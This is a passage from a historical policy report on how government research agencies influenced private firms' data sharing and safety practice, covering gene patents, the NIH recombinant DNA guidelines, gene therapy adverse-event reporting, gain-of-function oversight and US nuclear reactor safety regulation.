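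Scientists instead rebuilt the data without Myriad. Robert Nussbaum, a geneticist in San Francisco, organised the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, which asked clinics to send in the reports Myriad had issued to their patients, with the names removed. The reports went into ClinVar, a public archive run by the NIH. An international group then combined ClinVar with other collections in a database called BRCA Exchange. By 2018 it held more than 20,000 variants, according to Cline and colleagues' paper on the project that year, and an expert panel had classified several thousand of them. This was possible only because doctors and patients had their own copies of the results.

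### Patents or ordinary competition?

DuPont and Myriad were unusually assertive, so their cases alone don't show that patents are the main reason scientists withhold things from each other. Surveys of scientists suggest the reasons are more complicated.

The best evidence that commerce is to blame for withheld data is a 1997 survey by Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science*. It covered faculty at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding, and 2,167 (64 percent) replied. About 20 percent of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in three years, for reasons such as filing a patent, keeping a lead over rivals or holding back unwelcome findings. About 9 percent had refused to share results with another university scientist. Faculty commercialising their research had roughly three times the odds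 of delaying publication and more than twice the odds of refusing to share.

*Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (Campbell, Clarridge and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 1,849 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 universities about requests made after a paper was published. Of the geneticists who had asked for data or materials, 47 percent had at least one request refused in three years, although only about 10 percent of all requests failed. Because of refusals, 28 percent had been unable to confirm someone else's published findings. The 12 percent who admitted refusing a request mostly gave everyday reasons. Eighty percent said that supplying the material took too much effort, 64 percent wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent wanted to protect their own.

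*View from the Bench* (2005), by John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen, is the clearest challenge to the idea that patents are to blame. They surveyed 414 academic, government and non-profit biomedical researchers. Hardly any had delayed a project because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned one. Only about 5 percent regularly checked whether a patent covered their work. But 19 percent of their most recent requests for materials failed. In a fuller analysis, *Where Excludability Matters* (2007), Walsh, Cho and Cohen found that refusals were more likely when the two scientists were competitors, when the material was costly to supply, and when the supplier had a history of commercial activity. Whether the material was patented made little difference.

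Commercial work may make scientists more secretive. Those with business interests withheld more in both the 1997 and the 2007 analyses, and survey answers may understate financial motives if people are reluctant to admit them. Another possible explanation is that scientists have always guarded their lead, and that those who start companies often have the most valuable results and the most rivals. Neither survey can rule out this explanation, because nobody assigned scientists to commercial work at random.

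The findings conflict less than they appear to, since the surveys measured different things. A patent can delay a paper, because an inventor needs to file before publishing. Once the paper is out, an academic can usually ignore the patent and repeat the work, but not if a colleague refuses to send the mouse. Paperwork was rarely the obstacle to sharing between universities. In the National Research Council's *Finding the Path* (1999), Lita Nelson, who ran MIT's licensing office, described the standard one-page transfer agreement as often painless.

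Studies of the human genome support the same conclusion. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect, on average, on later research or product development. Williams (2013) studied genes whose sequences the company Celera had temporarily held under contracts that restricted their use. Follow-on research and development on those genes was 20 to 30 percent lower, even after the sequences became public. Control over the data or the physical material therefore seems to matter more than a patent on its own. DuPont's patents mattered because the company enforced them and universities complied out of fear.

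### The Bayh-Dole Act since 2025

After the DuPont agreements, the NIH issued guidelines asking its grant holders to share research tools widely. The Bayh-Dole Act does not require this, and it lets universities grant exclusive licences. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) cites a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* arguing that exclusive licences keep other scientists from using new basic knowledge, and that universities should have incentives to make discoveries freely available. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the law, credits it with more than 19,000 startups since 1996. Both claims could be true, since a licence that helps a company raise money for one product can also shut out people who want to use the same discovery for something else.

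The federal government's recent interest has been in money and compliance. On 8 August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Harvard that the department would review its federally funded research and was preparing to march in on its patents. *March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, lists the three alleged failures: Harvard was late in disclosing inventions to the government and choosing whether to own them, did not give the required preference to American industry, and did not take effective steps to put inventions to practical use. Harvard had issued no response by late October.

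According to the Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that campaigns for strong patents, no administration had ever exercised march-in rights. But the letter is weak evidence of how the government would use these rights in ordinary circumstances, because the administration had also terminated Harvard's federal grants, which a court restored, and was considering barring the university from all federal funding. Marching in would not make unpublished data public, and stricter enforcement of the reporting duty would only give officials a fuller list of inventions.

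Lutnick has also said that taxpayers should receive half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has since issued a funding announcement under which recipients may have to share revenue. A government that took half the income would profit from exclusive licences, so it would have less reason to press universities for the free sharing that the NIH won from DuPont.

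In 2023 NIST published separate draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to use march-in rights. According to a February 2026 GAO report, most public comments supported using these rights to lower drug prices, although studies estimate that this would affect only a few drugs. NIST had not finalised the guidance by December 2025.

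## Genetic engineering: NIH safety rules that companies followed voluntarily

The NIH could press university scientists to share their research tools because it paid for their work, and in the 1970s it had used the same power to set safety rules for genetic engineering. The rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money, yet dozens registered with the agency, and several submitted their production plans for its approval. Because the arrangement was entirely about safety, it is a better test than the drug or lithography agreements of whether a research agency can influence companies it does not regulate.

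### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene and may also make the protein it codes for. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, and some soon worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Irving Johnson, vice president of research at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that the company also stopped its work, although nobody could have forced it to.

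In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the next day. In the summer of 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by the NIH official Bernard Talbot, describes how they were developed.

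The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. For riskier experiments they had to weaken it further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight, and send the NIH data on how well it survived.

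Each institution also needed a biosafety committee of at least five people to review projects. From 1978, a fifth of the members had to come from outside the institution and represent the local community. The committee had to report significant accidents, illnesses or violations to the NIH within 30 days.

The only penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. The NIH could suspend or end its support for one project or for every project at the institution, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A university with NIH money for recombinant DNA work therefore had to apply the rules to its privately funded experiments as well. Companies without grants faced no penalty.

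### The scheme for companies

In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the rules compulsory for institutions that the NIH did not fund. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, chose a voluntary scheme instead, and the NIH added it to the guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI. A company could register its experiments and ask the NIH to interpret a rule or certify new combinations of microbe and carrier DNA. It could also submit its biosafety committee's membership for the NIH to check, and 51 companies had done so by mid-1983.

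Companies worried most about keeping their information confidential. The Freedom of Information Act covers NIH records, and an inventor who reveals an invention too early can lose the right to patent it. A. R. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, warned that a safety law without protection for confidential information would nearly destroy the prospects for patents.

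Part VI let a company show its papers to the health department's FOIA officer before formally submitting them. If the officer thought the department would have to release them, the company got them back. The NIH also consulted the company about the wording of public notices, and the advisory committee discussed companies' applications in closed sessions.

These protections probably persuaded companies to show the NIH more than they otherwise would have, but they had drawbacks. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a company could withhold information relevant to safety by calling it a trade secret, even if the department disagreed. Some members of the advisory committee objected to closed sessions and stayed away, so the committee reviewed industry's plans without their expertise.

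The scheme mattered most when a company wanted to move from the laboratory to the factory. The guidelines prohibited cultures larger than 10 litres unless the NIH agreed that scientists had thoroughly characterised the DNA and shown it had no harmful sequences. Johnson explained that 10 litres was roughly what an ordinary laboratory centrifuge could conveniently handle. Nobody had suggested that a larger batch of a safe organism was more dangerous, and drug companies were used to containing much larger volumes.

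The 10-litre limit was a serious obstacle for human insulin. Genentech, a young California company under contract to Lilly, inserted the genes for insulin's two protein chains into K-12, and the partners announced their success in September 1978. But at that volume, it took several batches to produce a few milligrams of each chain.

In September 1979 the advisory committee began reviewing companies' requests to exceed the limit. Applicants had to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment as well as the organism. The NIH later approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone, interferon and the hormone somatostatin. It made some early approvals conditional on the right to inspect the plant, and carried out at least one inspection. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that studies workplace hazards, also visited Lilly's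 facilities and published a favourable report.

Scrutiny soon became lighter. From September 1980 a company only had to name the containment level it would use, and its own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met that standard. The NIH could still send visitors, but only to gather information. It kept control of the biological questions, and companies needed a new approval each time they scaled up the same process, a requirement many thought pointless.

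The advisory committee also had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, sixteen months after it began judging companies' production plans. Industry supplied some of the missing expertise. Lilly and other companies helped the government develop compliance procedures, and Johnson and a Harvard scientist gave a federal subcommittee a paper on K-12, the reliability of commercial equipment and the training of operators. This information was useful and the government would have struggled to find it elsewhere, but it came from a company with a product waiting for approval.

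Several committee members feared that the public would mistake their review for a guarantee. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, said in 1980 that "Voluntary compliance is the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was approving projects it had no authority over.

### Why companies joined

Companies had good reason to expect a law if they did not cooperate. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure the whole research community followed the guidelines. The next year a committee of federal agencies recommended extending them to industry by statute, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills. None reached the floor of either chamber, so the threat of legislation had faded by the time Part VI existed. The threat can therefore explain industry's support for a voluntary scheme better than it can explain why companies kept signing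 up in the early 1980s.

Some state and local governments made the NIH guidelines compulsory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. Princeton, Berkeley, several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the guidelines compulsory. Companies that already followed the guidelines were prepared to comply with most of these laws.

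Liability gave companies another reason to join. If an altered microbe made someone ill, a court would probably compare the company's conduct with the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a company that had ignored them would almost certainly be found negligent.

Lilly also needed patients, doctors and drug regulators to accept insulin made by altered bacteria, and Johnson wrote that the company expected many people to think the method risky. Lilly probably wanted the apparent "stamp of approval" that troubled the advisory committee. It did not need the NIH's data or compounds, unlike the drug companies that later signed CRADAs with the agency.

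The government also offered inventors a small reward for following the guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes a scheme in which an inventor who certified compliance could get a patent decision up to six months sooner. The certificate did not have to cover any part of the guidelines that would make the inventor lose patent or proprietary rights.

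Finally, compliance was fairly cheap and became cheaper. Drug manufacturers already used similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination. As experiments continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a January 1980 revision lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12, which scientists used in about 80 percent of studies. By 1981 researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels.

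The rules still had some effect on companies. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some drug firms faced delays because they had to build better containment facilities, and that two European groups gained about a year's lead while the guidelines prohibited Americans from cloning the hepatitis B virus. These are rare examples in this history of companies changing their practice, at some disadvantage to themselves, to follow rules that did not legally bind them.

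### Compliance and breaches

By early 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had endangered anyone, and none by companies. It thought this could mean either that the system was working or that people were not discovering or reporting breaches. For companies, the second explanation is hard to dismiss, because the NIH rarely visited them and could not punish them. There was also less evidence after November 1980, when the NIH stopped registering or reviewing about 97 percent of permitted experiments, even at universities.

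The figure of 51 companies is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in total were using the technique. Those that registered may have had the least to hide, or may have made the products that most needed public acceptance.

The known breaches were at universities. At the University of California, San Francisco, scientists cloned rat genes using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, according to Robert Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission. In another case, Harvard experiments went ahead without the required agreement with the NIH. Scientists competing to publish first had an obvious temptation to bend the rules. In a 1980 case, a researcher's graduate students seem to have been the first to raise questions.

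The best-known offender was Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980, without his university's approval, he put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in Israel and Italy. He resigned as head of his division, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding and put conditions on his later applications. The penalty was severe by the standards of academic science, but it worked only because Cline depended on grants, and the NIH could not have used it against a company that received none.

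### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Cline's experiment was an early attempt at gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. By the 1990s the NIH's advisory committee was reviewing proposed gene therapy trials in public, and the guidelines required researchers to promptly report serious adverse events, such as deaths and dangerous illnesses, to the agency. The FDA also received safety reports but generally kept its files on unapproved products confidential, so other researchers and the public could learn of these events mainly through the NIH.

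In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme, but he was not gravely ill when he joined, and the disease seemed unlikely to have killed him. The researchers had used an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry the gene into his body.

The NIH then pressed researchers across the field for overdue reports and received many. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy: Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses* counted 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported 39 of them (5.6 percent) on time, and the other 652 were new to the NIH. Distillations, a history of science magazine, gives the same figures for the seven years before Gelsinger's death.

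Distillations describes the 691 as a count of volunteers, but one patient can have several adverse events, so California Healthline's wording is probably more accurate. Both apply the figure to gene therapy in general, while some other accounts limit it to trials that used adenoviruses. Many patients in such trials were already dying, so their disease rather than the treatment may have caused many of the events. But nobody outside a trial could judge the cause of a death without a report, and many of the late reports did not explain the cause.

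Researchers produced this information quickly, which shows that they already had it. It is less clear whether prompt reports would have saved Gelsinger, because officials would have had to spot a pattern among hundreds of sick patients and then act on it.

Some of the missing information was deliberately kept secret. In a notice quoted in Relias Media's *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*, the NIH complained that some researchers and companies had begun to label trial plans or adverse events confidential. The advisory committee worked in public, so it could not review material with that label. Companies had a commercial interest in keeping bad news from competitors and investors. A trial plan might well contain a real trade secret, but it is much harder to see why a patient's death would be one. The NIH proposed that researchers report every adverse event to it immediately, and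 that its staff pass the reports straight to the committee.

The narrower final rule, issued in 2001, required quick reports only of serious events that were unexpected and possibly connected with the treatment, which brought the NIH into line with the FDA. The advisory committee also examined other trials using adenoviruses and published its findings as *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002). In 2019, the NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials and collecting these reports, leaving both tasks to the FDA. This removed some duplication, but it also ended the role of the agency that had tried to make the reports public.

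The heaviest penalties in the Gelsinger case came from outside the NIH's guidelines. In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the university's gene therapy institute. The university later closed the programme and paid the federal government $514,000 in a settlement. James Wilson, who had led the institute, agreed in 2005 to five years of restrictions on his human research.

### Privately funded work on dangerous pathogens

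The gap that Part VI tried to fill has never closed, and it is most worrying today for gain-of-function research that makes a virus or other pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. Scientists do some of this work to predict how diseases will evolve and to prepare vaccines. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who holds certain listed pathogens, whoever pays for the work, but a laboratory could make an unlisted microbe more dangerous.

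President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 oversight policy. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office had 180 days to write a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation needed to carry it out.

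The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. For institutions that take federal money, it is much stricter than the 1976 guidelines. A scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy's obligations for private research are weaker.

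| Who pays for the work | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| A federal agency | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and independent review of projects that might qualify |
| A private funder, at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution must look for such work and report it once a year to its main federal life-science funder |
| A private funder, at an institution with no federal money | Nothing binding, though the government "strongly" encourages similar oversight |

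The annual report improves disclosure, because officials will learn about some private projects they could not see before. The public may learn little, because agencies will treat the information as proprietary where appropriate. An institution that ignores the encouragement may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later, which could matter to a vaccine manufacturer but not to a company that never expects to deal with the government.

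According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work would require a new statute. The policy leaves private research to a working group of agencies, which will explore further rules or legislation. It also exempts purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. However, another group will monitor advances in AI and biology.

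Some object to extending the restrictions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology, a professional body, thought the policy's definitions were so broad that it would hamper responses to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather see more spending on safe facilities and training.

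In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biomedical laboratory research on biohazards, including unaltered disease-causing microbes. The draft, in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, so it would still leave out most companies without grants. The NIH asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance elsewhere, the same problem that Part VI addressed in 1980.

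The executive order also called for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a pathogen, and for extending that screening to laboratories without federal funding. The new screening policy covers only federal grantees, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The organisation, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, argues that Congress should extend screening to everyone else and that the legislative text for this already exists.

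## Nuclear power: national laboratories, reactor makers and the operators' institute

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme from 1947 to 1975, had more power over companies than the NIH, which could only ask those without grants to follow its safety rules for genetic engineering. The AEC could refuse to let a company build or operate a nuclear power plant, and it owned the laboratories that studied how a plant might fail. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also made it responsible for promoting nuclear power, and the AEC kept bad news from the public more than once for fear of harming the industry.

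After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the plants set up their own inspection body. It too kept its findings secret, but used them to press its members to improve.

### The agency and its laboratories

The AEC did most of its work through contractors. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees and its contractors had about 125,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that later took over nuclear regulation. Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Phillips Petroleum ran the main reactor safety tests in Idaho.

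The AEC's licensing staff decided whether a reactor was safe enough, but the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which was also trying to get new kinds of reactors built, controlled the safety research. When the licensing staff wanted an experiment, they had to persuade this division, which did not always tell them what a project would cost or when it would finish.

The four companies that made reactors tested some of their own equipment and shared the cost of a few government projects, such as studies of pipes and pressure vessels. They saw little need for more safety research. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the subject, complained that the AEC spent too much effort on accidents with "only a remote probability of occurrence". The government's budget office asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

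### The accident study the AEC did not publish

In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million of cover for nuclear accidents to the $60 million that private insurers offered. To estimate the harm a disaster might do, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote a study called WASH-740. They assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water, its safety systems failed and radioactive material escaped from the building. They estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

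The Act covered only plants licensed before August 1967. In 1964 a leading member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked, almost in passing, for an updated study before any extension of the Act. Some officials hoped that newer safety equipment would improve the figures. But reactors had grown, so the update assumed a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, up from 100 to 200 in the 1957 study. The Brookhaven scientists also refused to count on safety equipment that might fail. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. They soon dropped casualty figures as too uncertain and too likely to cause alarm, but they still calculated that an accident could contaminate 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion of damage.

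Any result would be awkward for the AEC. Opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, would quote a frightening estimate, while a reassuring one would suggest that reactor owners no longer needed government insurance. John Palfrey, one of the AEC's five commissioners, told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

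Officials showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, which urged them not to publish the results. In June 1965 the AEC instead sent Congress a two-page letter describing major accidents as even less likely than before, but with consequences that could be "substantially more" serious. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When the campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey, who had earlier wanted to publish, replied that no new report existed or was planned.

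The damage figures would have been hard to interpret because nobody knew how likely the accident was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that an AEC contractor gave two estimates, one of up to one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation and the other of less than one per 100 million years. Walker thinks that scientists lost little when the AEC shelved the update, because it contained no important new insights. But companies had seen drafts that the public could not, and had influenced the decision to withhold them.

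The AEC released the drafts in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, attributes the release to a FOIA request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of scientists critical of the AEC. By then the contents were eight years old and the AEC faced a new controversy over reactor safety.

### What the laboratories doubted about emergency cooling

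A reactor's fuel sits in thousands of thin metal tubes, and water flowing past them carries away the heat. Shutting down the reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 percent of full power. If a large pipe bursts and the water escapes, the fuel can overheat and melt. An emergency core cooling system pumps or sprays new water into the reactor fast enough to prevent this.

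Until 1966 the AEC relied mainly on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactive material if the cooling failed. Then experts reviewing two large proposed plants realised that a melted core might break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident.

The AEC appointed a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge, with six members from industry and five others from research institutions that the AEC funded. In 1967 the task force reported that existing cooling systems were reliable enough. Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of the conclusions rested on judgement rather than solid fact, and considered writing a dissent. The AEC published the report with a press release that did not mention the findings.

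Phillips planned a much better test, in which it would build a small reactor in Idaho and deliberately break a cooling pipe to see what happened. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) dates the $19.4 million programme to 1963 in its own history. But the AEC redesigned the experiment in 1967 to concentrate on emergency cooling, AEC managers were dissatisfied with Phillips, and money was short. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because the AEC preferred to spend on breeder reactors, which would produce more fuel than they used. By early 1970, the AEC expected the nuclear tests to begin no earlier than late 1974.

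Meanwhile, the manufacturers relied on computer programs to predict how a reactor would behave after a pipe burst. Scientists at Idaho and Oak Ridge ran smaller experiments, and by early 1971 several results had contradicted the predictions.

| Issue | Manufacturers' calculations or tests | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Would emergency water reach the fuel? | Yes, in time to cool it | About 90 percent flowed out through the broken pipe in an Idaho model |
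| How far would the fuel tubes swell and block the water? | No more than 60 percent | Possibly more than 100 percent, at Oak Ridge |
| When would the tubes become brittle enough to shatter? | Not below 2,700°F | After two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, at Oak Ridge |

The Idaho model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, so water had fewer ways to get past the break. The tests showed that the programs used to license real reactors could be wrong about something important, but because of these differences they did not show that real cooling systems would fail.

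The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while a task force studied them. It did not tell its congressional committee until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971, and on 19 June the AEC issued interim rules. These limited the fuel tubes to 2,300°F in an accident and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water arriving in the first phase would be lost. Some plants would have to cut their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2, near New York City.

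The laboratories' findings changed how companies ran their plants, at some cost to the companies, but the experiments alone were not enough. The AEC had the legal power to impose limits, and it was in a hurry because the results had become public, licensing boards needed an answer and Congress was about to hold hearings.

### The hearings of 1972–73

The interim rules satisfied few of the doubters. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the 2,300°F limit would always keep the tubes from turning brittle. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to approve the plant. Opponents could now raise the same objection at every plant, so in January 1972 the AEC opened a national hearing to settle the matter.

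Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the leading critics, describe a hearing in which the AEC appointed its own employees to judge the evidence. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups that relied on the Union of Concerned Scientists for technical work. The critics had no laboratory, but they obtained internal memoranda and could question the government's experts under oath. AEC staff and scientists from Oak Ridge and Idaho then publicly described doubts they had been raising in private. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, named colleagues at several institutions who shared his doubts. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff member who disagreed with its position.

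In December 1973, after about six months of sessions over a year and a half, the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F and restricted how much of a tube's thickness could corrode. The doubters won only part of what they wanted, because the manufacturers kept their basic designs.

Later evidence mostly supported the designs. A committee of the American Physical Society, summarised in FAS's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), found no reason for substantial short-term concern, though it urged continued work on safety. When the Idaho reactor finally began its deliberate accidents with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the programs had predicted. The AEC had probably been right that the systems would work, but in 1971 it lacked the evidence to be so confident, as scientists in its own laboratories pointed out.

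Congress broke up the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety rules, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy (DOE), took over the research, promotion and weapons work. The cooling dispute had helped to discredit the AEC, but the breakup had other causes too. A federal court had rebuked the AEC in 1971 for neglecting environmental law, President Nixon wanted to reorganise energy policy, and other congressional committees resented the single committee that had controlled atomic energy.

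### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a serious accident. It hoped his estimate would finally supersede WASH-740. Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 put the chance at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million officials had expected. Much of the risk came from small leaks and human error, while the AEC had concentrated on breaks in large pipes.

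In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor slowly lost water. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck. They recovered in time, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

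The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. No law required it, and the utilities pay for it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes it as self-regulation through peer review, and says the industry created it because it recognised that any one company's actions affect all the others. Another bad accident anywhere could have closed every plant in the country.

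INPO sends teams to watch a plant's people at work for about two weeks, usually every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know which shortcuts people take and can spot them quickly. They compare the plant with the best practice in the industry, while the NRC checks compliance with the law. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, output and unplanned events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO explained that plants and their head offices can compare these figures across the industry, and that serious gaps lead to a formal finding called an "area for improvement".

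Each plant also receives an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5, which the chief executives see but the public does not. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Michael Morris, whose company owned one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, said he always knew what was happening at the nuclear units and was less sure about the coal-fired ones. An executive whose plant has a low rating has to face competitors who would share the consequences of an accident.

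Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor owners to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant, now more than $150 million for each reactor they own. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and despises the NRC, calls this a suicide pact and argues that it is why the companies police one another. Devanney also says a plant outside INPO would find insurance almost impossible to obtain. The owners' mutual insurance company, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurance threat is strong, but companies probably feared public opinion and the regulator at least as much. The shared liability had also existed for four years before Three Mile Island without producing anything like INPO.

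Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the company's board only after the shutdown, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem well, but it needed the regulator's shutdown to get the company to act.

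### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

INPO also analyses incidents and sends warnings to every operator, the kind of communication that had failed before Three Mile Island. The NRC receives these reports, and its staff have been able to read plant evaluations, on the understanding that the NRC will not publish them.

GAO (1991) found that the public could learn less when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). On about a dozen occasions in two years, the NRC had not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. The operators still got the information, so the immediate loss to safety was probably small, but local residents, journalists and independent engineers lost a notice they could otherwise have read.

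In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for INPO's incident reports and sued under FOIA when the agency refused. At the time, courts considered business information confidential if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to get or cause the owner substantial competitive harm. Most utilities had local monopolies, so they had difficulty proving competitive harm. The industry argued instead that plant employees had spoken frankly to INPO and might stop if their remarks became public. Jackson (1990) was one of several rulings in the long case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*.

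In August 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Under the new rule, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), FOIA's exemption for business information protects any financial or commercial information that someone gives the government voluntarily and would not normally release to the public. The agency no longer had to show that publication would cause any particular harm.

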